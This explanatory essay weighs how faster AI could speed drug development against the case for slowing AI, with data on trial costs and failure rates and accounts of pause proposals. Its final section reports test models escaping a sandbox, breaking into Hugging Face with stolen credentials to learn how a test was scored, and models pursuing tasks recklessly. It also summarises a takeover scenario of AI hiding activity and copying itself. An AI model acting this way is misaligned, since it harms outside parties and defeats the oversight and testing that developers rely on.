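# Faster AI and Medical Progress: The Benefits of Speed and the Case for Slowing Down

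## How a new medicine is made, and what slowing AI would mean

Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for new antibiotics, design vaccines and choose molecules to test as drugs. If AI brings a cure forward by a year, it saves people who would have died waiting, so many argue that slowing AI development would lead to more deaths. Others answer that the risks of advanced AI outweigh this benefit. They fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend, especially in a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Still others doubt that reducing these risks would mean delaying cures, because medical progress may be limited by steps that AI cannot speed up, or because governments could slow other AI while letting medical AI continue.

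When a treatment arrives later than it could have, the delay causes illness and deaths. Estimating that harm takes some knowledge of how a drug gets from an idea to a pharmacy, because AI saves time only at steps that are held up for lack of something AI can provide.

### From a target to a pharmacy

Suppose a team wants a pill that slows a kidney disease. It begins with a target, the molecule in the body (or, for an infection, in a microbe) on which the drug should act. Most targets are proteins. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes the usual steps from there. The team looks for genetic or biochemical evidence that ties a protein to the disease, then tries to confirm that changing the protein's activity would help. Next it searches for "hits", molecules that bind to the target. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design*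 puts the number of possible drug-like molecules of up to 30 atoms between 10^20 and 10^24. No laboratory can test them all, so chemists have long used computers to narrow the search. They then rework the best hits repeatedly until one binds tightly, dissolves and looks safe enough to go further.

The team tests this candidate in cells and animals to see whether it is toxic and whether it works against the disease. If the results are good, the company asks the regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) for permission to test it in people. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in 20 to 80 volunteers, and Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, usually in 100 to 300 people (*Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery*). Phase 3 measures benefit and side effects in many more patients, comparing the drug with treatments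 doctors already use. The company then sends all its data to the regulator, which decides whether the company may sell the drug.

Before an approved medicine reaches patients, the company has to manufacture it in quantity and make every batch alike, doctors have to prescribe it, and someone has to pay for it. The company usually runs further studies after launch (Phase 4). High prices make patients less likely to take a medicine as prescribed, and American prices are two to three times those of other countries.

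### Time, money and failure at each stage

That price comparison appears in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which mainly estimates the cost of each stage. It draws on databases covering 2000 to 2018, including thousands of contracts that companies signed for trials, whereas most earlier estimates relied on manufacturers' own reports. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) provides newer failure rates, based on 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023 in the database of Citeline, a company that sells data on drug pipelines.

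| Stage | Months until the next stage starts | Cash cost, $ million (2018) | Share that moves on, Sertkaya and colleagues | Share that moves on, Chancellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory tests | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68.0% | – |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60.2% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 21.0 | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 89.3 | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88.3% | 91.8% |

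The months add up to a little under ten years, not counting the search for a target. *Trained Immunity* puts the whole process at 10 to 15 years. Of 100 candidates that enter animal testing, 68 reach Phase 1, about 41 reach Phase 2, 15 reach Phase 3, and eight or nine reach the market. A drug that enters Phase 1 has a 12.5% chance of approval by Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, and 6.7% by Chancellor's. Part of the gap may come from how drugs are counted. Citeline defines a programme as one drug for one disease, so a drug that a company tries in five diseases counts five times.

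Chancellor's 6.7% is also lower than the figures from earlier analyses of the same database, which were 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. Some of this decline is because companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase 1 and look for early signs of benefit there. They therefore drop weak candidates before the expensive trials, and the Phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. Phase 3 success also fell, which this change does not explain.

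Over a longer period, drug failure rates show little sign of improvement. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, gathered 25 publications with failure rates going back to 1963. On average, 89.7% of the drugs that entered trials in the 1960s failed. The figure fell to 79.5% in the 1980s but was back at 90.8% in the 2010s. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it, and a critic has disputed their view that poor animal models cause the failures. The failure rates come from other people's studies and do not depend on that view.

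Developing a successful drug costs an average of $172.7 million in cash, including about $41 million for studies after approval. Including spending on drugs that fail raises the average to $515.8 million. Investors also wait years for a return, and when Sertkaya and colleagues accounted for this by adding an 11% annual cost of capital, the average rose to $879.3 million. On the same basis, the average was $378.7 million for drugs against infections and about $1.2 billion for cancer drugs. Other published estimates of the overall average range from $314 million to $4.46 billion.

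How much of this cost falls in the early stages matters for AI. Santoro (2026), in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that designing the molecule "was never the expensive part". Work before human trials does account for only 6.8% of cash spending. But a company has to test about twelve candidates in animals for each one that reaches the market, and it waits longest to recover this early spending. When Sertkaya and colleagues included failures and the cost of capital, the early share rose to 40.2%. That figure is uncertain because they relied on a ratio from older work by DiMasi and colleagues instead of measuring the share directly, but it suggests that cheaper and faster early work would be worth more than Santoro allows.

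### Waiting for patients

Human trials take up most of the time needed to develop a medicine, and computation can't eliminate all of it. An antibiotic trial can often show within weeks whether the infection has cleared, but a cancer trial may take years to show whether tumours come back. In the data of Sertkaya and colleagues, Phase 3 lasts 32.8 months for drugs against infections and 57.7 months for cancer drugs. Phase 2 has the same problem on a smaller scale, and so do the studies after approval, where a rare side effect shows up only once many people have taken the drug for a long time. Researchers can shorten the wait if they find an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts the later outcome. But they first have to follow patients to show that it does.

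Some of the delay has other causes. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development in 2025 at 10 years, which it attributes to slow enrolment and gaps between trials as well as the length of the trials themselves. Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at the company, which runs trials for drug makers, gives more detail in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The median had fallen to 8.9 years in 2024 before rising again. Enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. Between trials, programmes sit idle while companies make decisions and arrange staff. O'Dwyer, who has services to sell, thinks AI could help with both problems. Companies can recruit patients faster or decide sooner, but they still need five years to measure a five-year survival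 rate.

### Two ways to fail

Most drugs that fail do so for one of two scientific reasons. The molecule may be poor, for example because it poisons the liver or because the body breaks it down before it reaches the target. Or the molecule may work as designed but not help patients, because the target does not drive the disease. (Filipova and colleagues attribute 23.5% of failures to commercial and other non-biological causes.) According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Phase 1 chiefly tests the molecule, and Phase 2 tests the idea that the target drives the disease.

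The second kind of failure appears to be the larger problem. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of all drug failures to lack of efficacy and a quarter to lack of safety. In *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014), the drug company AstraZeneca reviewed its own small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. Lack of efficacy had closed 57% of its projects in early Phase 2 and 88% in late Phase 2, figures that *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* repeats. Bio-IT World's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014) reported that in 40% of the efficacy failures, the project teams said they had lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. But a drug with a good target can still lack efficacy because it went to the wrong patients or never reached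 the right tissue, and AstraZeneca's review lists both among the things a project has to get right.

Why would companies with large research budgets so often choose the wrong target? Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, offer an answer from simple probability. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Suppose 100 of them play a causal part in a given disease, and suppose researchers test all 20,000 with experiments that detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. They will find 80 of the 100 true causes. They will also get 995 false alarms from the other 19,900 proteins. So 995 of 1,075 promising results, or 92.6%, are wrong. In general, where γ is the share of candidate proteins that are true causes, α the false-alarm rate and 1 − β the detection rate:

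false discovery rate = α(1 − γ) / [(1 − β)γ + α(1 − γ)]

A company that takes one of these false alarms into trials ends up years later with what Hingorani and colleagues call "an expensive demonstration that the target plays no role in the disease".

The 92.6% is a rough estimate. The model assumes that researchers start from proteins picked at random, which they don't, and the 100 causal genes are an educated guess. With 1,000 causal genes per disease, the same formula gives about 54%. Still, if bad targets are a major reason drugs fail, drugs with better evidence for their targets should do better in trials, and they do. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes whose targets had support from human genetics with programmes whose targets had none. A target has such support if, for instance, people who carry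 a variant of its gene get the disease more often. The supported programmes were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market. In most disease areas the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, where success depends on whether the drug works. Only 4.8% of the target–disease pairs then in trials had genetic support.

### Specialised and general-purpose AI

Specialised AI is a model built for one kind of problem, such as predicting protein structures or reading mammograms. Drug companies use it mostly in the early stages. Insilico Medicine, for example, reports that it took a year and a half and about $2.6 million to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for safety testing. Santoro puts the traditional time at four to six years. The company's best-known product is rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. It counts as an AI-discovered drug, one whose target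 or molecule researchers found or designed largely with AI, though there is no agreement on how much AI the label requires.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that the largest share of AI-assisted programmes at small drug companies used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that was already known. Fewer used it to find the target. This focus on molecule design may be why AI-discovered drugs have so far had above-average success rates in Phase 1 but only average ones in Phase 2.

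General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task. The main examples are the large language models behind chatbots and agents, and frontier AI means the most capable of them at a given time. A hospital might use a language model to read doctors' notes and find patients who qualify for a kidney trial, which could help with the enrolment problem. The same model could write software or answer a question about tax. General-purpose models can also write the code for specialised ones or run them as tools, so slowing general-purpose AI could slow specialised AI somewhat, even if no rule mentions medicine.

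### What "slowing AI" can mean

A slowdown is any policy that makes frontier AI advance more slowly than it otherwise would. These policies would affect medicine in quite different ways.

The bluntest way to slow AI is a pause, a halt to training or deploying more capable frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. If the pause covers only training, companies can still release models they have already trained and find new uses for them. Under a deployment delay, the developer finishes a model but holds it back, perhaps while outside testers examine it. Hospitals and drug companies then get it some months later than they might have, though the developer's own staff may use it in the meantime.

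Safety conditions let a developer continue as long as it passes certain tests or keeps certain safeguards in place. They might cause a long delay or none. But a condition can hinder medical research even without delaying AI development. For example, if a model has to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, it will refuse some vaccine researchers too.

The effect of limiting computing power on medical research depends on what is limited. A government could cap the computation used in any single training run. If the cap were high, it would not affect most specialised medical models, which need far less computation than a frontier model. A limit on the number of chips or data centres could affect drug companies more, since they rent the same machines as everyone else and would have to compete for fewer of them.

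None of these measures by itself withdraws a model already in use. That would require a separate order or a decision by the developer to retire it. A laboratory that designs antibodies with today's software could continue doing so during a pause, and a drug halfway through Phase 3 would stay on schedule. Medicine would lose the help of better models that were delayed. If those models would have found new targets and molecules, the loss would fall mainly on patients a decade or more later, because the drugs would still have had to go through trials. If they would have sped up enrolment or the decisions between trials, the loss would come sooner.

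## The case that delay costs lives

Many people who want AI to advance quickly are thinking of patients who cannot wait. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People die of diseases that better science could cure.
2. Advanced AI would do that science much faster than people can without it.
3. So each year of delay costs lives that speed would have saved.

Few people dispute that better science could save lives. The journalist Kelsey Piper notes in *The Costs of Caution* (2023) that about 150,000 people die every day and that five million families a year bury a child under five. The claim that AI would greatly speed up the science is harder to support because it is a forecast. Even if the forecast is right, delaying AI by a year might not delay cures by a year. People who accept that a slowdown would lead to more deaths still disagree about whether those who impose it are responsible for those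 deaths.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed case that AI would transform medicine. He worked in biology and neuroscience before AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work on its own for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought then that it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after that.

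He doesn't expect it to cure everything at once. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only where intelligence is in short supply. Amodei lists what else could hold research back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years.
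- **Data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements but few clean ones. Amodei once collected data on proteins, and he complains that such data often fail to show which kind of cell a protein came from.
- **Complexity.** In the chemistry of the body, so many things affect one another that it is hard to change one and predict the result.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the paperwork around clinical trials.
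- **The laws of physics.**

Amodei thinks only the last of these is absolute. The others would limit AI at first, but it would then find ways around many of them. It might, for example, develop a test in cell cultures that replaces an animal experiment, or find ways to make trials cheaper. To do this, AI has to do more than analyse existing data. Amodei pictures a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs lab robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things.

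His estimate of the speed-up starts from the history of biology. He thinks more than half of all progress comes from a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, and that most of these are tools for measuring or altering living things. His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes a larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of them could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The projects behind them were often small and poorly funded. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

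If AI made medical progress ten times faster, 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that AI could compress 100 years into one, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes a certain amount of time.

These numbers are educated guesses, as Amodei says himself, and the history behind them is selective. In hindsight, it is easy to see that CRISPR could have been developed sooner if someone clever had noticed it, but nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas that clever people pursued for 25 years without result. There is now at least one candidate for the kind of discovery he has in mind. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism.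 But one possible tool is far fewer than ten a year, and it is even further from being a treatment.

The obvious difficulty is the length of human trials. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a very large study to tell so small a benefit from chance. The standard statistics support him here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

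n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average benefit and σ measures how much patients vary. The trial needs about 1,600 patients per group if the benefit is a tenth of σ, but only 64 if it is half of σ. Amodei also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

Trials of stronger drugs need fewer patients and often show a benefit sooner, but a company can't observe ten-year side effects in one year, however well the drug works. COVID-19 was also unusually quick to study because so many people were catching it. Amodei concedes part of this, noting that if AI doubled the human lifespan within his timeframe of five to ten years, nobody could confirm it by then.

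Amodei makes several predictions, including a doubling of the human lifespan, reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and prevention of Alzheimer's disease. He thinks some rare cancers would probably persist and existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse. Some readers find this too cautious, since AI might keep improving until it far surpassed any human scientist. Amodei also expects AI to keep improving, but thinks the other limits would matter increasingly as it did.

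### What the heads of AI companies have promised

Other company heads have made similar forecasts with much less supporting argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the White House in January 2025 that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. That September he wrote in a blog post that AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer with ten gigawatts of computing power. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might end disease "within the next decade or so".

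Hassabis was more guarded about the science at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said AI can automate coding and mathematics more easily because the answers can be checked, while a chemist may have to make a compound and test it, which takes longer. He also thought AI could solve problems that people had already posed but could not yet come up with new hypotheses. At the same meeting, Amodei said that AI "will help us cure cancer" and "may help us to eradicate tropical diseases".

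Amodei's claims have since become bolder. *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (The News International, 2026) reported that he wrote in August 2026 that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years. In November, *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a video that Anthropic made for investors ahead of selling shares to the public, in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He now counts from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI, as he did in his 2024 essay, and no longer makes an exception for some cancers. In their letter to the same investors, the founders are more careful, writing that AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing" these diseases.

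Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timeline impossible, and Constantin reports that doctors and a biotech executive also objected. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that drug executives have similar doubts and say AI cannot bypass trials and approvals. At the 2025 median of ten years in clinical development, a drug that reaches pharmacies in late 2036 would have to be entering its first human trial about now. So the promise depends almost entirely on Amodei's claim that very effective drugs could get through trials in a fraction of the usual time. According to the letter, AI already cuts the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". That may shorten the gaps between trials, but not the trials themselves.

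The case for speed can also start from much smaller gains. *Must AI cure cancer?*, a newsletter article by a writer who favours faster economic growth, argues that people set the bar too high when they ask AI for miracle cures. For decades the cost of developing a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years, and just reversing that would be a great achievement. The article cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could bring a drug to market about three years sooner and cut development costs by 25 to 30%. About a year and a half of that time would be saved in early discovery, and much of the rest through faster recruitment and data analysis. This is far easier to believe than a century of progress in a decade, but it also means that delay would do much less harm, because a slowdown would put off a modest improvement instead of the end of most disease.

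The company heads who made the largest promises have also said that AI should slow down. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked only for limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. By 12 September he was calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", while building it too fast is "reckless". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed. These men have an obvious interest in promising cures, since they are asking investors for money and the public for patience, but they evidently don't think the cures settle how fast to go.

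### The Costs of Caution

Piper had reached a similar position in 2023, when some people were calling for a moratorium on AI development. Josh Cason objected to the idea on Twitter on behalf of people with terminal illnesses, who might not live until Christmas. Piper favoured moving much more slowly, but she thought he deserved a full answer.

She writes that tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers work on problems such as vaccines, cancer and ageing, but many useful questions get no attention because there aren't enough people. An AI that could do a top researcher's work would remove that shortage. She cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a future model could also run tens of millions of tasks in parallel, and she expects the number to be higher for superhuman AI. Medicine might then have hundreds of millions of researchers. She argues that someone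 who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

A thousand times as many researchers would not make research a thousand times faster. Amodei also assumes millions of tireless experts, and he expects a tenfold gain. A common objection to Piper's essay is that scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, and most of the waiting came from trials, manufacturing and distribution. That is a good reason to expect cures later than the enthusiasts do. It does less than it seems to against the cost of delay, as a simple sum shows:

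year of the cure = year the AI arrives + years to find the cure + years of trials

Suppose the AI arrives in 2035, finds a cure within a year and needs ten more years for trials. Patients get the cure in 2046. If a slowdown delays the AI until 2036, they get it in 2047. The trials take ten years either way, so the slowdown still delays the cure by a full year. The delay would be shorter only if the cure also depended on something the AI couldn't speed up. For example, researchers might need the results of a study that follows patients until 2040. Then the AI could arrive a few years late without delaying the cure.

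Piper wanted her readers to take the harm of delay seriously, because she had seen people argue for caution as if only "trivial toys" were at stake. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted to slow AI down, because she thought the risk of a catastrophe "there's no recovering from" was too high. Her judgement depends on the assumption that researchers have not made much progress on building AI systems safely.

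### Causing a death or failing to prevent one

Suppose a government slows AI, a cure arrives a year late, and a patient dies in that year. Did the government harm the patient, or did the patient only miss out on a benefit?

People who defend slowing down tend to say that a patient who dies before a cure is found has missed out on a benefit, not suffered a harm. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has not harmed the people who die of the disease, and neither has an agency that turned down her grant application. Patients can't sue either of them, though they can sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer. Most people would say that the disease killed the patient, and that nobody has a right to discoveries that scientists haven't made yet. On this view, calling delay a "harm" is unfair to supporters of regulation, because people expect a much better justification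 for a policy that hurts someone than for one that fails to help.

Defenders of speed reply that a government that blocks AI development stops other people from helping, which goes beyond declining to help. If someone holds a gun to a surgeon's head and the patient dies on the table, the gunman has harmed the patient, and a law that forbids companies to develop AI also works by force. Opponents answer that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient too, though nobody forced him, so force can't be what makes the difference. The difference may be that the surgeon had already taken on a duty to this patient. If someone forces a scientist to retire, the person wronged is the scientist, not the patients the research might have helped.

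Many defenders of speed think the only point that matters is that the patient dies, whoever is to blame. In their view, a death should be prevented regardless of who is responsible, and calling it a "forgone benefit" does not comfort the dying person. Supporters of regulation can accept that the death harms her and still deny that the regulator is responsible for it.

The comparison with the surgeon fits some kinds of slowdown better than others. It fits a legal ban on training larger models, which stops willing developers. A company that holds back its own model is more like the scientist who retires, and a government that stops subsidising data centres is more like the agency that refuses a grant. Even a ban differs from the gunman's threat if the research endangers other people. A coastguard is justified in stopping a rescue boat that is about to run down other swimmers, even though the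 person it was going to save may drown. Drug regulators already act partly on this principle. They make companies test drugs for years, knowing that some patients will die before a good drug reaches them, and most people accept this because untested drugs could kill more.

Whether the deaths count as harm or only as a withheld benefit affects how strong a justification a slowdown needs, but not how many people die. People who hold either view have to weigh those deaths against what the slowdown might prevent.

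### What has to be true

For the argument to count strongly against a slowdown, several things have to be true at once:

- **Medicine must be short of what AI can supply.** Critics say that intelligence is not what medicine lacks. If they are right, even a brilliant virtual biologist would spend most of its time waiting.
- **The help must come from the AI that a slowdown would hold back.** If today's models or specialised AI can find most of the same drugs, a pause on frontier AI costs few lives.
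- **The drugs must work in patients.** Amodei's timetable needs drugs so effective that trials become short. The more modest forecasts need AI to improve the odds of success or save time between steps.
- **The treatments must reach people who would otherwise die.** Amodei himself is less sure that AI can overcome poverty and corruption than that it can invent cures.
- **The lives saved must outweigh the added danger.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares advanced AI to risky surgery, which a patient may sensibly choose if she would soon die without it. Whether that is a good reason to hurry depends on how likely the operation is to kill her, and on whether waiting would make it safer.

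## The case for slowing AI even at a cost to medicine

Many people who want to slow AI accept that some patients would die waiting for cures. They favour a slowdown anyway because it would delay cures rather than prevent them. If AI advances too fast and kills everyone, or permanently takes control away from people, nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

A patient who dies during the delay doesn't get a second attempt either, and supporters of a slowdown have nothing to offer her. They argue that a catastrophe would kill patients like her too, along with everyone who could have lived to see the cure, and, for those who count later generations, would prevent them from ever existing. A reader who commented on Piper's *The Costs of Caution* openly accepted this trade-off, comparing AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Scientists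 could do more of that work but hold back because of the risk. The reader thought AI should be no different, even if some people miss a treatment "developed a few years too late".

This argument justifies a slowdown only if the danger is real and people can use the extra time to reduce it. The slowdown also has to end at some point, because under a permanent ban some of the delayed cures might never come.

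### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more reason than most people to want a quick cure for cancer. Yet in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026), she writes that she found herself hoping GPT-6, then OpenAI's next major model, would be a disappointment. She learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. One in four women with the mutation get breast cancer by the age of 40. Her mother, who also has the mutation, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. Pierson is 35, and surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before the essay appeared. She also knows Dario Amodei, who worked on early cancer tests when she was a student and helped her enter the field.

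Pierson doesn't expect to lose much by waiting. Like Hassabis, she thinks AI does best where it can quickly check its results, as in chess or coding. In cancer research, by contrast, data are limited and researchers can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. AlphaFold, the specialised AI that predicts protein structures, has not yet transformed drug development. Her students now analyse medical data by telling an AI in plain English what they want.

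She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure and would welcome it if that were its only effect, but she worries about everything else it will do. She cites the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people might use it to make biological weapons, so at first it stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. That left Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down completely for several weeks. A hurried release doesn't necessarily bring medical benefits sooner, because researchers may not be able to use the model.

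According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson would wait longer for medical gains if that gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of meaning. AI could have these effects without causing human extinction. A writer at The Argument takes a similar view. The writer is less convinced than Piper that AI could cause extinction, but thinks its effects on work and education alone make it riskier than any other technology.

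But these harms are a weaker reason to delay a cure than extinction would be, because societies can recover from many of them. Pierson's willingness to wait also depends on her view of the science. If AI were about to cut cancer deaths by 95%, as Amodei predicts, waiting would do far more harm than she assumes. Pierson has a high risk of cancer but not a terminal diagnosis. She can accept the delay only for herself, and a patient with months to live might choose differently.

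### What the appeals ask for

The best-known calls to slow AI differ a great deal in what they would stop, and when.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the strictest limits. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

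Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers can train a model to behave well in tests, but they can't infer from this what it will do once it is powerful enough to ignore them. Soares describes how AI systems could then learn to hide their activity, copy themselves and make themselves more intelligent, until they run automated factories and no longer need people. If he is right, a ban would leave patients no worse off in the long run, because the AI that was supposed to cure them would have killed them. Supporters of a treaty imposing such a ban concede that it would mean giving up some useful AI, ending the American lead and creating openings for authoritarian governments.

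The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, released a narrower statement in October 2025. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The signers disagree on whether to call their demand a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, not a temporary pause. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

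The statement would leave most of today's medical AI alone. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several signers who want more AI for medicine. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, for instance, wants developers to build tools that help cure diseases "rapidly", but not autonomous machines smarter than people. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

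In 2026 similar calls came from inside AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a mechanism that would let the whole world pause together. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter later had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison's blog.

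The letter's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI. They fear that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and that progress will then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They want to be able to slow down later, but they aren't asking anyone to do so yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

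The letter's wording allowed people with quite different views to sign it, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban". A colleague who writes as viemccoy, addressing followers who want to end death and disease, promised to fight to make sure "we don't pause forever". Soares thought the letter far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed similarly about its safety.

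The signers are also a small minority of employees, though they include many of the most senior researchers. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

Others soon asked for more. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google calling for a pause on AI development. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree immediately on a common pace and keep to it until safety work had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems (New York State Assembly, 2026).

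That month Amodei, who by then wanted the industry to slow down, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its promises. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported such warnings alongside a complaint from the New York Assembly member Alex Bores that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

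### What current models have done

An incident that July alarmed many of the signers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Nolan reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated and concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

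Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks people have read too much into such incidents. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026), he notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside systems, but only because testers had connected them to the internet by mistake, which he considers human error rather than rogue AI. He concedes that the OpenAI case is more serious, but thinks the remedy is better testing and that defenders learned something useful from the attack. A month later, however, Anthropic concluded that its own models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it called the behaviour misaligned.

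These incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably make capable models stay within limits. They are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction, because the models were pursuing a narrow task and Hugging Face stopped them. To conclude that AI will kill everyone, one has to assume that far more capable systems will misbehave in the same way and that nobody will be able to stop them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening within the next decade at over 10%, but that figure is his personal judgement and no experiment has measured it.

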